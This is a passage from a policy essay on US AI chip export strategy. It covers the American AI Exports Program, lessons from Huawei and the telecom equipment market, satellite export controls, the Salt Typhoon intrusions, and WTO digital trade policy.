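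British engineers had invented many of the early machine tools, but American industry used them more widely. Gun factories learned to cut parts so precisely that each would fit any gun of the same model. Makers of sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars adopted the method. New colleges, many funded by federal land grants, trained large numbers of mechanical engineers, and professional societies got firms to agree on the sizes of screws and other parts. Toolmakers also used machine tools to build better ones, a mild version of the feedback that Amodei expects from AI, yet the methods still took decades to spread.

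Ding's case supports domestic diffusion, the spread of a technology through a country's own economy, much more directly than it supports exports. The United States gained because its own factories used machine tools. It also sold them abroad, and in the 1870s the American firm Pratt & Whitney equipped arms factories in Germany, but this didn't make Germany dependent on the United States or let it catch up in the use of machine tools. This history may reassure someone who worries about selling a technology, since buyers don't also get the engineers who know how to use it, but it gives little reason to think that exporting in itself makes a country powerful.

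Parts of the argument cause problems for the trade view. If a country becomes powerful by using AI widely, then chips that help Chinese companies use AI more widely add to China's power, and Huang's billion customers are not reassuring. The extra power might be small, since Ding has argued elsewhere that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. And while chips are scarce, American hospitals and factories can't use the ones that are exported. A government that followed Ding's argument strictly would probably spend money on teaching people in ordinary firms to use AI before helping to finance a data centre in Jakarta.

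### How the export programme works

The Trump administration has put more effort into exports. The diplomacy and security section of its July 2025 AI Action Plan begins by recommending that the US export the full AI stack to every country willing to join an American-led alliance. The plan argues that these countries will otherwise turn to rivals. MeriTalk reports that the plan told the Commerce and State departments to work with industry on "secure, full-stack AI export packages". The same section also calls for tougher enforcement of chip controls, so the plan combines the two views.

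President Trump signed Executive Order 14320 on the day the plan came out. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up what became the American AI Exports Program. The department announced the programme on time, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*, but it did not accept proposals until April 2026. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described delays and confusion in the rollout.

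A group of companies, called a consortium, applies with a package that covers five layers:

- hardware, such as chips and servers
- data pipelines and labelling
- AI models
- security
- applications for a particular use, such as health care or farming

The consortium must name at least one target country or region, identify its foreign competitors there, and explain how the package would serve the American national interest. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*, officials then consider the package's cybersecurity and the risk that someone will misuse or divert the technology. They favour markets where American help could lead a buyer to choose American technology over Chinese.

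If Commerce approves, American diplomats offer the package to foreign buyers as part of what officials call a menu. The consortium also gets faster export licence reviews and priority for federal loans or insurance. An exporter can therefore go through both a promotion office and a control office in the same department for the same chips.

Companies submitted 78 applications by the end of June 2026. *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (IANS, 2026) reports that David Fogel, a Commerce official, said this was three times what the department had expected, and that officials worried about a lack of staff. On 16 November Commerce approved the first 33 consortia. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, in line with Trump's preference for the term "super intelligence". In one of the packages, described in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports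 list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026), the software company Salesforce offers AI agents that run on its own and other companies' models, using its cloud system on American infrastructure.

Sixteen months after the executive order, the programme had produced a catalogue, but it was too early to say whether anyone would buy from it. Deals between governments were moving faster. Also in November, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) announced an agreement that allows exports to Qatar of advanced chips worth tens of billions of dollars.

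### Deals that would have happened anyway

A subsidy changes something only if the sale would have failed without it. IFP notes that American companies already accounted for more than half of all investment in AI data centres outside the United States in 2025. The two federal agencies most likely to finance the programme may lend or insure about $305 billion over six years, and that total also has to cover roads, mines and power stations. The largest American cloud companies expected to invest about $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone. Government money on this scale can help a particular deal in a poor country, but it can't set the direction of the industry.

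*An AI Exports Program Without a Map*, an essay on the rules Commerce published in April, argues that the programme will miss the places where it could help. It points out that the government published no list of priority countries and left companies to choose their own, and companies will naturally choose markets where they already have customers. The first deal that the Korean press linked to the programme was a 250-megawatt data centre that the American company Reflection AI and the retail group Shinsegae planned in South Korea, a rich American ally. Meanwhile, Huawei built about 70% of Africa's 4G networks and offers its chips, cloud services and models there as a single package. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, also want the administration to stop approving deals that industry would pursue without it.

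An official might answer that it makes sense to decide what to offer before choosing the markets. In late November the Commerce Department began taking applications from companies with a specific sale in mind. They need to supply only the layers that the sale requires, which should make the programme more useful to buyers with modest needs. The programme also seems to allow government support for sales that consist mainly of chips.

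### Do chips sell models?

Krishnan's slogan about market share does not specify which market. The Action Plan's talk of a full stack suggests that chips, models and applications will spread together, but the record in China suggests otherwise. In the AI Frontiers count mentioned earlier, 100 of 103 models (97%) used American chips, but all 103 were Chinese.

The figure supports half of the lock-in claim. Chinese developers did stay with American hardware, though the count can't show how much of this was due to CUDA and how much to the quality of the chips. But the chips also helped them build models that compete with American ones. The count covers models rather than users, so it doesn't show which models people in other countries chose. AI Frontiers reports that in September 2025 Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most popular family of open models in the world. Many businesses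 prefer a model that they can run privately and adapt, and most of the best models of this kind were Chinese. More American chips in the world may therefore lead to more use of Chinese models.

AI Frontiers argues that officials have learned the wrong lesson from 5G. A country that buys Huawei's 5G equipment must use Huawei's software with it, but an AI chip can run anyone's model.

Dean Ball, the main drafter of Executive Order 14320, has conceded that data centres built with American help could end up running Chinese models. To prevent this, he proposes that, with government support, an American AI developer join a chip supplier and a data-centre operator to build the site, then stay to run AI services for the host country. OpenAI already has a similar scheme, OpenAI for Countries, which offers versions of ChatGPT adapted to local needs. According to AI Frontiers, most announced deals were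 still plain hardware sales at the end of 2025.

Ball's remedy ties buyers to American models much more firmly than buying chips does, and they may object for that reason. IFP writes that most countries "want American technology, but not American dependency". Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria have good reasons to deal with both the United States and China. IFP suggests placing data centres inside the buyer's country and using confidential computing, in which the chip keeps data encrypted in memory while working on it, so that the American operator can't read it. However, the operator could still switch the service off.

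The export programme allows for this wish for independence. If American officials agree, a company from the buyer's country can be the main supplier of either the hardware or the models in a package. A package offered under the programme could therefore contain mostly American chips and run a foreign model.

### Following 100,000 chips

The effects of a sale depend on who buys. Reuters reported at the end of December 2025 that Nvidia planned to charge Chinese customers about $27,000 for an H200, so 100,000 of them would cost $2.7 billion. Nvidia's gross margin in the financial year mentioned above was 75%. At that margin, it would keep about $2 billion after direct production costs, and about $700 million would go to TSMC, memory-chip makers and other suppliers. If Nvidia spent its usual tenth of revenue on research, the sale would fund $270 million of research. If the buyer were Chinese,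 a 25% tariff on the full price would also bring the American government $675 million, and either Nvidia or the buyer would bear that cost.

The buyer gets a great deal of compute. An H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ training operations per second. At 40% of that speed, which is realistic for a large training run, 100,000 H200s would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the common threshold for extra scrutiny.

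The table follows the same chips to four different buyers.

| Buyer | Who earns from the chips afterwards | Who gains compute | Who controls the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese AI developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| A Malaysian company that rents chips to anyone | The Malaysian company | Its tenants, including Chinese developers if the law allows | The tenants |
| An American cloud company with a site in Malaysia | The cloud company | The customers it accepts | The customers, or an American developer whose model they use |
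| A partnership of the kind Ball proposes | The American operator and AI developer | The partnership, which sells answers to the host country | The American AI developer |

Leaving the tariff aside, Nvidia earns about the same in every row, so Huang has no commercial reason to prefer the American cloud company to the Chinese developer. But the two sales affect the United States very differently. Selling to the Chinese developer increases America's share of the chip market and may reduce its share of the model market.

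AI Frontiers argues that renting can also bring in more money than selling. If the American cloud company charged $2.50 an hour for each chip and kept the chips busy 80% of the time, it would take in about $1.75 billion a year, or $7 billion over four years. Its profit would be much smaller, because it would have to pay for the chips, the building and the electricity. But the income would continue as long as the customers stayed, and the company could cut off a customer who broke the rules.

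American export law has begun to favour this arrangement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect in November, requires a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries where the risk of diversion is high. American companies that meet certain reporting requirements are exempt, so the Malaysian company in the table would have to apply for a licence but its American competitor nearby would not.

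## What does the record of telecommunications policy show?

The officials who designed the American export programme had Huawei in mind. The Chinese company sells more telephone-network equipment than any other, and the US government has spent years trying to persuade other countries to stop buying from it, with mixed success. The two sides of the AI dispute draw different lessons from this episode.

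### How North America lost its equipment makers

In the late 1990s the two largest makers of telecoms equipment were North American. Lucent, AT&T's former manufacturing arm, had revenue of $38.3 billion in 1999, and Nortel of Canada made up more than a third of the value of the Toronto stock exchange. Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and Nortel went bankrupt in January 2009. Motorola, another leading American maker, agreed in 2010 to sell its network business to Nokia.

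*Who Lost Lucent?*, Robert Atkinson's essay in American Affairs, gives several causes for Lucent's decline. The Justice Department pressed for decades to break up AT&T, and AT&T's equipment arm lost a guaranteed customer in the break-up. A 1996 law then opened the American telephone market to competition and set off a building boom. Lucent and Nortel lent new telephone companies the money to buy equipment, and hundreds of those companies failed. Both manufacturers also cut research to meet share-price targets. Wang Jianzhou, a former head of China Mobile, similarly blames Western firms for chasing short-term profit and making poor acquisitions, according to Light Reading.

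Atkinson also claims that without Huawei, Nortel and possibly Lucent would still exist. The dates don't fit this claim very well. Lucent's annual revenue fell from $30 billion to $12 billion in the two years after the market crashed in 2000. Huawei's revenue in 2002 was only about $2 billion, according to *There Is a Solution to the Huawei Challenge* (Hart and Link, 2020). Huawei was too small to have caused the collapse, but it probably made recovery harder because it began taking customers as the market revived.

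China got some of its early knowledge of the telecommunications industry from a Western company that obtained an exemption from export controls. In the late 1970s the Chinese government asked foreign manufacturers to share their technology through joint ventures. They all refused until the Belgian subsidiary of the American company ITT agreed to transfer its System 12, then the most advanced telephone switch. COCOM, the Western allies' Cold War committee on exports, restricted such transfers, but ITT and the Belgian government successfully lobbied for an exemption. According to ITIF's *How China’s Mercantilist Policies Have Undermined Global Innovation* (2020), other manufacturers then had to form joint ventures or lose the Chinese market. Imports fell from 100 percent of that market in 1982 to zero in 2000.

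### Cheap equipment and cheaper money

Huawei's prices are generally at least 30% below its competitors'. The company attributes this to cheap labour, efficient management and its competitors' "laziness", while American critics attribute it to the Chinese state.

*State Support Helped Fuel Huawei's Global Rise* (Yap 2019), a Wall Street Journal investigation, gives the largest estimate of state support. It found that Huawei had access to as much as $75 billion, including about $46 billion in loans and credit lines, up to $25 billion in tax breaks, and smaller sums in grants and land discounts. More than $30 billion of this was credit lines for Huawei's customers, and Huawei told the newspaper that customers had seldom used more than a tenth of the main one. Without these credit lines, the total is about $45 billion, much of it tax relief that other Chinese technology companies could also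 claim.

Hart and Link found 99 loans made between 1997 and 2019, worth $14.8 billion in all, that helped customers in 46 countries buy Huawei equipment. African borrowers received 57 of them, averaging about $82 million each. Huawei has played down the loans' importance. In 2011 a spokesman said that customers had received only $2.99 billion from the China Development Bank since 2005, while Huawei's sales had exceeded $110 billion, according to the Taipei Times (2011). A few months earlier, Huawei's deputy chairman had put the bank's lending at $10 billion, according to China Daily (2011), which is still less than a tenth of sales.

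Most of Huawei's sales did not depend on Chinese loans, but in a poor country a loan could decide the contract. In 2009 Huawei offered Pakistan a surveillance system for Islamabad that the city could not afford. The Export-Import Bank of China lent $124.7 million over 20 years at 3%, waived most of the interest, and required Pakistan to choose Huawei, according to court filings that Yap cites.

A simple calculation shows how much such a loan is worth. Suppose that the bank waived all the interest and Pakistan repaid $6.235 million a year for 20 years. At a discount rate of 6%, roughly the Chinese benchmark rate at the time, the present value of the repayments is

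6.235 × (1 − 1.06⁻²⁰) / 0.06 = $71.5 million

The loan therefore works like a 43% discount on top of Huawei's low prices. Ericsson could have offered equivalent equipment at the same price and still lost the sale. Lucent also lent to its customers, but it bore the losses when they failed, whereas Huawei could leave much of that risk to state banks.

Beijing also gave Huawei a protected home market. It ordered the state-owned phone companies to buy at least 70% of their 4G equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese company, and Hart and Link expected the share to reach 90% for 5G. They also expected China to account for at least half of the world's 5G equipment market, which would reserve about 45% of world demand for Chinese suppliers. Beijing protected this market while foreign firms were still eager to sell, which complicates the trade view's warning that export controls create a protected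 market for Chinese firms.

With these advantages, Huawei expanded quickly in countries that larger suppliers had neglected. *The Huawei Moment* (Rubin, Loera Martinez and colleagues, 2021) reports that by 2001 the company had training centres in Angola, Egypt and Nigeria. Its share of the world market for mobile-network equipment reached 10% in the mid-2000s and about 20% by 2014.

### Warnings and bans

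In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee advised American phone companies not to buy from Huawei or ZTE. It feared that China could use the equipment to spy or to shut down networks in a crisis. Rubin and colleagues quote Thomas Donahue, a former White House cyber official, who considered disruption the greater danger. The largest American carriers bought almost nothing from Huawei, but some small rural carriers bought its equipment because it was cheap.

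There was little public evidence that Huawei had helped China spy through its equipment. British specialists who examined its software reported serious defects in 2019 but blamed poor engineering, not the Chinese state. Huawei said it would never hand over customers' data. Its critics pointed to a 2017 Chinese law that requires organisations to support state intelligence work. They worried mainly about what Beijing could order the company to do later, which inspecting its current software could not reveal.

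Australia effectively banned Huawei from its 5G networks in August 2018. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, so suppliers needed a licence to sell it American technology. But the restriction generally did not apply to goods made abroad if controlled American components made up no more than 25% of their value, so TSMC in Taiwan could keep making the chips that Huawei designed.

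The Commerce Department closed most of that gap in 2020. In May it began requiring a licence to supply Huawei with chips that Huawei had designed if a foreign factory made them with American equipment or software. In August it extended the rule to chips designed by other companies. Almost every advanced chip factory uses American machines, so TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September. The rules let Washington block the sale of a Taiwanese product to a Chinese customer even if the product contained no American parts.

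The chip rule also led the British government to reverse its policy on Huawei within two months, after American diplomacy had failed to do so in more than a year. In January 2020 the government had allowed Huawei to supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of 5G networks. In July it told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of the year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Britain's cybersecurity agency had concluded that it could no longer vouch for Huawei's products if the company had to replace familiar chips with unfamiliar ones.

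The State Department built a coalition called the Clean Network, which promoted excluding Chinese suppliers from phone networks, cloud services, app stores and undersea cables. By January 2021 it had about 60 member countries, though membership did not require them to remove anything. *An AI Exports Program Without a Map* notes that the Clean Network also proposed financing for trusted suppliers. Nokia had asked for such financing, telling American officials that buyers would have a real choice only if several suppliers could offer similar loan terms, according to Nextgov's *State Department Brings Financing Partners to Help Fund Huawei Alternatives* (2020).

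Sweden banned Huawei from its 5G networks in 2020, and Canada did the same in 2022. In 2024 Germany agreed with its operators that they would remove Chinese components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026 and replace the Chinese software that manages the rest of the networks by the end of 2029. The operators could keep their Chinese antennas.

### The price of changing suppliers

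Removing installed equipment was expensive even in the United States, which had little of it. Congress set aside $1.9 billion to reimburse small carriers, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved costs of $4.98 billion. For several years carriers could recover only about 40% of these costs, and some had to delay the work. Congress authorised the missing $3.08 billion in December 2024.

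Estimates of what it would cost Europe to exclude Chinese suppliers varied widely. In 2019 the GSMA, a trade association of mobile operators whose members include Huawei, said that a ban would add €55 billion to the cost of Europe's 5G networks and delay them by about 18 months. Strand Consult, a Danish telecoms consultancy, estimated that replacing Chinese equipment would cost only about $3.5 billion, because operators would soon have replaced most of the older equipment anyway. The British government expected its own restrictions to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

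Strand Consult's point about the age of equipment matters even if its figure is too low. An operator that changes suppliers when its equipment is due for replacement pays mainly the difference in price, while one that changes a year after installing a new network pays for most of the network twice. The US government began its campaign in 2018, just before operators started buying 5G equipment on a large scale. The timing was less favorable than it should have been because the first 5G networks mostly relied on the 4G equipment already in place.

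### What the restrictions did to Huawei

Huawei's revenue continued to rise for two years after 2018, fell sharply in 2021 and has since nearly recovered.

| Year | Revenue (billions of yuan) | Main event |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 721 | American campaign begins |
| 2019 | 859 | Entity List |
| 2020 | 891 | Rule on foreign-made chips |
| 2021 | 637 | First full year without TSMC |
| 2022 | 642 | |
| 2023 | 704 | Phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip |
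| 2024 | 862 | |
| 2025 | 881 | |

These figures come from Huawei's own reports, including its *2021 Annual Report* and its 2025 results, which also put research spending at 21.8% of that year's revenue (Huawei 2026). Nearly all of the fall in revenue in 2021 came from consumer products, where sales halved, partly because Huawei had sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor. Sales to phone companies fell only about 7%. Huawei sold hundreds of millions of phones, and each new phone needs the best available processor. Base stations, which connect phones to the network, need far fewer chips, and Huawei had built up stocks.

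Huawei's revenue in 2025 was the second highest in its history, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Sees Revenue Growth Slow in 2025 as Earnings Remain ‘Steady’* (2026), but that doesn't mean the restrictions had no effect. Revenue grew by 19% in 2019. If it had grown by even 10% a year after 2020, it would have reached about 1,436 billion yuan in 2025. The actual figure was 39% lower. Nobody knows how fast Huawei would have grown without the restrictions, but losing five years of growth is a serious setback for a technology company.

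Huawei's share of the world market for network equipment, the main target of the security campaign, has risen by about three percentage points since the American restrictions began, according to an analyst at the research firm Dell'Oro cited in RCR Wireless News' *Telecom equipment market rebounds* (2025). Bans have nonetheless shrunk the market open to it. In the first half of 2025, Huawei had 31% of the world market and 21% of the market outside China, according to TelecomLead's *Huawei hikes share in global telecom equipment market* (2025). Its share outside North America reached a record 41% for the full year, according to the Signal Integrity Journal (2026). These figures imply that Huawei has roughly 30% of the market outside both China and North America, even though several countries there ban it.

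Huawei's recent gains also have a more ordinary cause. In the first half of 2026 it gained share outside China, while Ericsson and Nokia together lost about three percentage points. IEEE ComSoc's *Telecom Equipment Market Extends Recovery as AI Infrastructure Spending Accelerates* (2026) attributes such shifts partly to each company's sales of the fast-growing optical and routing equipment that connects data centres. Phone company executives also rate Huawei's technology very highly, though often only in private, according to TelecomTV's *Huawei still the one to catch in global telco tech sector*.

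ITIF predicted in 2020 that the export ban was unlikely to work because Huawei could buy what it needed elsewhere or make it. The prediction was right about network equipment but wrong for several years about phones. The controls hurt Huawei most where it needed large numbers of the newest chips, which AI developers also need.

### Two lessons from one defeat

Kratsios's view that the United States lost to Huawei because it had no package to offer comes from his own experience. In CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), he recalls that during the first Trump administration he urged foreign ministers to remove Huawei's equipment, but they still did not want Western technology, even though he thought it was better. He wants American export and development banks, which are used to financing aircraft and ports, to finance AI too. He thinks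 the task is easier this time because "we actually have a U.S. alternative".

That difference is larger than he suggests. No American company sold a complete 5G network, so U.S. diplomats were asking other countries to buy from Sweden, Finland or South Korea. A task force at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) therefore recommended that the United States join those three countries in financing Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung. Better loans might have kept Huawei out of more networks, but most of the profit would have gone to foreign companies.

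Supporters of restriction put more weight on timing. Rubin and colleagues argue that Washington failed to monitor its own industry's decline and did not use the tools it had when officials raised security concerns. By the time it acted, Huawei's equipment was on masts across Europe, Africa and Asia. Kratsios seems to accept this too. Meridian's *A Conversation with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* summarises him as saying that many countries found Huawei's equipment too cumbersome to replace even after hearing the security concerns.

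Someone can accept both lessons, since one concerns what to offer and the other when to act. They are harder to apply to AI chips because the United States is now the seller. With Huawei, Washington feared what a rival seller could do to its customers, whereas supporters of the strategic-weapon view fear what a customer in China could do with the chips. The Huawei case is therefore a good argument for reaching Kenya or Indonesia before Chinese suppliers do, but not for selling advanced chips to Beijing. The closer precedent for selling to Beijing is ITT's sale of its best switch and the know-how to make it, which helped China build an industry that later displaced Western suppliers.

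### Is an AI chip like a base station?

The case for exporting AI early also assumes that buyers will find it hard to switch suppliers. Telecom operators do find it hard, for technical reasons. A mobile network has radios on masts, processing units that turn radio signals into data, and a core that routes calls and internet traffic. The radios and processing units exchange signals in a format that usually works only with the same company's equipment, so an operator buys both from one supplier. Early 5G radios also used the existing 4G network to set up each connection, so adding another company's 5G equipment could mean replacing working 4G equipment too.

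An AI chip has no such tie to a particular model, as AI Frontiers argued against Kratsios. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, a university built a model called K2 Think on Alibaba's Qwen, tested it on chips from the American company Cerebras and offered it through data centres run by the Emirati firm G42. The country also has an extensive Huawei 5G network. New Lines Institute's *Tech Stack Diplomacy* uses the case to argue that many governments will take parts of both the American and Chinese stacks and try to develop their own, rather than choose between the two.

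AI becomes more like 5G when the customer buys a service.

| | Huawei 5G network | AI chips bought outright | Managed AI data centre or cloud contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing suppliers | Difficult | Easy, since the chips run any model | Limited to what the operator allows |
| Software updates | From Huawei | The owner's choice | From the operator |
| Foreign supplier's power to interrupt service | Considerable, through updates and support | Small, once the chips are installed | Complete |
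| What leaving involves | Replacing equipment on masts | Buying other chips when these wear out | Moving data and rewriting applications |

Kratsios describes the service case but does not distinguish it from the sale of chips. He expects governments to put tax records, health records and even applications for campsite permits into AI systems, and says it would be a big problem if the model behind them were not American. A ministry that did this would have trouble switching systems, because it would have to move its records, adapt its software and retrain its staff while keeping its services running. CSIS's *An “America First” Tech Stack Cannot Be America Alone* reports that Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei are already investing heavily in cloud services in Latin America, South-East Asia and the Middle East, using methods like those that worked for Huawei in telecoms.

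So the Huawei lesson is a much stronger argument for subsidising American cloud and AI services abroad than for subsidising chip shipments. It also gives buyers a reason for caution, because Washington cut Huawei off from its main chip supplier in 2020, and a government that rents an entire AI system from an American operator would be easier to cut off than Huawei was.

American officials have tried to weaken this kind of dependence in telecoms. They support Open RAN, a design with shared interfaces that would let operators mix radios and processing units from different companies. Hart and Link thought it could help smaller American suppliers enter the market. American officials thus favour interchangeable parts in telecoms, where the United States is behind, even though they hope for loyal customers in AI, where it leads.

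### Satellites on the munitions list

Communications satellites are a better test than telecoms equipment of how much strict export controls harm the country that imposes them. American companies dominated the satellite industry when Washington restricted its exports, whereas a rival led in telecoms equipment.

In the 1990s American satellite makers often launched on Chinese rockets, which were cheap. After two of these rockets failed while carrying American-built satellites in 1995 and 1996, engineers from the manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, helped investigate. Critics in Congress feared that their advice could also make Chinese missiles more reliable. In October 1998 Congress ordered the government to move commercial communications satellites and their parts to the US Munitions List, the State Department's list of controlled weapons. The change took effect in March 1999. Two months later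 a congressional committee under Christopher Cox published a report that supported the critics' fears.

Satellite makers now needed State Department approval for technical discussions with many foreign customers as well as for the sale itself. A single American part on the list could make a satellite built in France subject to American licensing. Buyers faced delays and could not be sure the State Department would grant the licence.

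The French company Alcatel Space responded by designing satellites without American parts controlled under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). It marketed them as "ITAR-free", and Chinese rockets could launch them without Washington's permission. One of the first, Apstar 6, was launched in 2005. Avoiding American suppliers completely proved difficult. In 2013 the American firm Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million over illegal exports of electronic components, some of which had ended up in the supposedly ITAR-free satellites. Alcatel's successor, Thales Alenia Space, then stopped offering them, after selling only a handful.

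The American share of the market fell sharply, although estimates depend on whether they count orders, exports or revenue. The Aerospace Industries Association, which lobbied for looser rules, reported a drop from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. Other industry figures show a decline from just over 60% in the late 1990s to about 40% in the following decade.

How much of this the controls caused is disputed. The association's comparison begins four years before the rules changed, so it includes any earlier decline. The telecoms crash reduced demand after 2000, and European manufacturers were merging into larger companies with strong government support. Customers ordered perhaps 20 large communications satellites in a typical year, so losing just three orders to Europe would cut the American share by 15 percentage points. But satellite operators said openly that they avoided American products because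 of the licensing rules, and without those rules Alcatel would have had little reason to design out American parts. The controls almost certainly did some of the damage, but we can't tell how much from the share figures.

In November 2014 the Obama administration moved most commercial communications satellites back to the Commerce Department's less restrictive list, while keeping the ban on exports to China. If the controls had caused the decline in American sales, sales should have recovered after this change. But orders for large communications satellites soon fell sharply worldwide, and SpaceX began building thousands of small ones for its own Starlink network. These changes make it hard to judge the effect of licensing by comparing market shares before and after 2014.

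The controls lost China launch business because most Western satellites contained American parts, but China still became a satellite exporter. It launched a satellite for Nigeria in 2007, with a $200 million loan from the Export-Import Bank of China covering most of the price. The controls hurt American firms because European firms could supply something nearly as good and did not face the same rules. An American restriction on AI chips would hurt American firms in a similar way if another country could offer a close substitute.

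### Salt Typhoon

The American case against Huawei rested on the claim that networks are safer with trusted suppliers. In late 2024 American officials disclosed that hackers working for the Chinese government, a group Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into the networks of several large American phone companies. The White House soon put the number at nine. The hackers collected huge numbers of call records, listened to some conversations of senior political figures, and reached the systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. By August 2025 the Federal Bureau of Investigation had identified victims in 80 countries. China denies responsibility.

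The large American carriers had almost no Huawei equipment. The hackers got in through stolen passwords and known flaws in products from trusted suppliers, including the American company Cisco. Cisco had released a fix for one of these flaws in 2018, but some operators had not installed it.

A trusted supplier is therefore not enough to make a network safe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an untrusted supplier gives a rival a 20% chance of getting in each year, and that weak passwords and unpatched software separately give it an 80% chance. The combined chance is 1 − 0.8 × 0.2, or 84%, and replacing the supplier reduces it only to 80%. If the operator had first cut the risk from passwords and software to 10%, replacing the supplier would reduce the total from 28% to 10%. Replacing equipment thus achieves much more in a well-run network than in a badly maintained one.

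Excluding Huawei still helps protect a network from losing its supplier's support in a war, which better passwords cannot do. An operator can expel a hacker, but it depends on its supplier for updates, repairs and spare parts, and Beijing could order a Chinese company to withhold them. The case for trusted suppliers is therefore stronger for keeping a network running in a crisis than for keeping its traffic secret. Similarly, a country that hosts an American-run AI data centre can be fairly confident that Beijing will not switch it off, but Chinese hackers may still be able to steal the model weights inside.

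Regulators gave less attention to maintenance than to suppliers. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that phone companies had a legal duty to secure their networks against intruders. In November, under new leadership, the agency revoked the ruling, saying it had misread the law and that phone companies were already improving their security voluntarily.

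## What does the record of internet and encryption policy show?

In the 1990s the Clinton administration treated the internet as commerce and asked other governments to leave it untaxed and lightly regulated. But it treated strong encryption, the software that keeps internet traffic private, as a weapon, and required a licence to export it. The two policies conflicted because customers were reluctant to send card numbers over a network that strangers could read.

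### A duty-free internet

President Clinton and Vice President Gore launched the commercial policy on 1 July 1997. The White House's official summary, *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, sets out five principles, the first being that "the private sector should lead". It also states that governments should avoid undue restrictions and keep any necessary law simple and predictable, and that rules written for telephones and television might not fit the internet.

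The administration had a clear trade motive. Its framework for electronic commerce put American exports of software, entertainment, information and professional services at well over $40 billion (most of the text is reprinted in Reagle, 1997, *W3C Activities Related to the US "Framework for Global Electronic Commerce"*). The administration planned to ask the World Trade Organization (WTO) to declare the internet tariff-free, and wanted to do so quickly, "before vested interests form to protect those tariffs".

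In December 1996, 29 participants concluded the Information Technology Agreement, which removes tariffs on computers, telecoms equipment, semiconductors and the machines that make them. It now has 82 participants, which account for 97% of world trade in these products, according to the US Trade Representative's page *Information Technology*. In 2015 more than 50 of them added 201 products, with trade worth over $1.3 trillion a year, according to the WTO's *Information Technology Agreement*. The agreement covers only tariffs, so a government that has promised to admit foreign AI chips duty-free can still block exports of its own.

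The benefits were uneven. India joined early, and its commerce ministry later complained that the agreement had almost wiped out the Indian industry. China raised its share of the world market from 2% to 14% between 2000 and 2011, so an American trade policy helped it become the world's main electronics manufacturer.

On 20 May 1998, WTO members promised in the *Declaration on Global Electronic Commerce* (1998) to "continue their current practice of not imposing customs duties on electronic transmissions". Charlene Barshefsky, the American trade representative at the time, called the principle "duty-free cyber-space" (quoted in Progressive Policy Institute, 2024).

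This promise, known as the moratorium, was weaker than it sounded. Members had to renew it by consensus every few years, and Jose (2026) explains in *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* that no government could bring a WTO case over a breach. Members also never agreed whether it covered only the transmission or also the value of the film or program being transmitted. Indonesia took the narrow view and created a tariff category for some digital goods. Still, no member ever charged a duty, which Jose attributes more to the practical difficulty than to the promise. Customs officers can't identify films in a stream of data as easily as they can in a crate.

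### The moratorium lapses

As digital trade grew, the promise not to charge tariffs on it began to look expensive to poorer countries. Exports of digitally delivered services reached about $4.8 trillion in 2024, roughly double the 2017 figure, according to WTO estimates reported in Murray's *US presses WTO to keep the global internet tariff-free forever*. In 2022 India, Indonesia, South Africa and others threatened to block the promise's renewal at the WTO's conference and gave way only in the last days.

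The moratorium expired in March 2026, when a WTO conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, failed to extend it. USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) blames Brazil and Turkey for blocking an extension to the end of 2030 that 164 members had accepted. Jose gives a less one-sided account, in which Brazil and Turkey favoured the usual two years and the United States, which had originally wanted a permanent ban, held out for nearly five. Hardly any members opposed the moratorium itself, but it lapsed because they could not agree on how long to renew it.

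Smaller groups have since tried to preserve the moratorium. Sixty-seven members are putting into effect an Agreement on Electronic Commerce that permanently bans such duties among its parties, and by May another statement making the same promise had 23 backers. In October the United States criticised the WTO's director-general for agreeing to act as the official keeper of the 67-member agreement, because the full membership had not accepted it, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026). The European Union defended her. The General Council meeting ended with the moratorium still lapsed, Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports.

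An answer from an AI model in another country is an electronic transmission too, so the lapse removes one obstacle to a tariff on foreign AI services. The lapse probably won't matter much, because a government that wants money from foreign AI companies can tax their local revenue without inspecting anything at the border, as France and Italy already do with large online platforms.

### Who won the open markets?

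American companies came to lead most of the markets that stayed open. Google handles about 90% of the world's web searches, and in 2025 Amazon, Microsoft and Google together took more than 60% of spending on cloud infrastructure.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to trade policy. European companies could use the duty-free internet on the same terms, but few of them became global platforms. In *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014), the legal scholar Anupam Chander gives much of the credit to American domestic law, which made websites less liable for what their users posted than European or Asian law did. American firms also had a large, rich home market and investors who would fund years of losses. They still lost some open markets. Naver in South Korea and Yandex in Russia both beat Google at search, helped by their knowledge of the local language.

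Supporters of the trade view can fairly cite this record as a success for open markets. It supports the American AI Exports Program less strongly, because the US government did not finance foreigners' use of Google or sell them American routers and search engines as a package.

### Nailing Jell-O to the wall

On 8 March 2000 Clinton gave a speech urging Congress to normalise trade with China. He predicted that liberty would spread "by cell phone and cable modem" and compared Beijing's attempts to control the internet to "trying to nail Jell-O to the wall".

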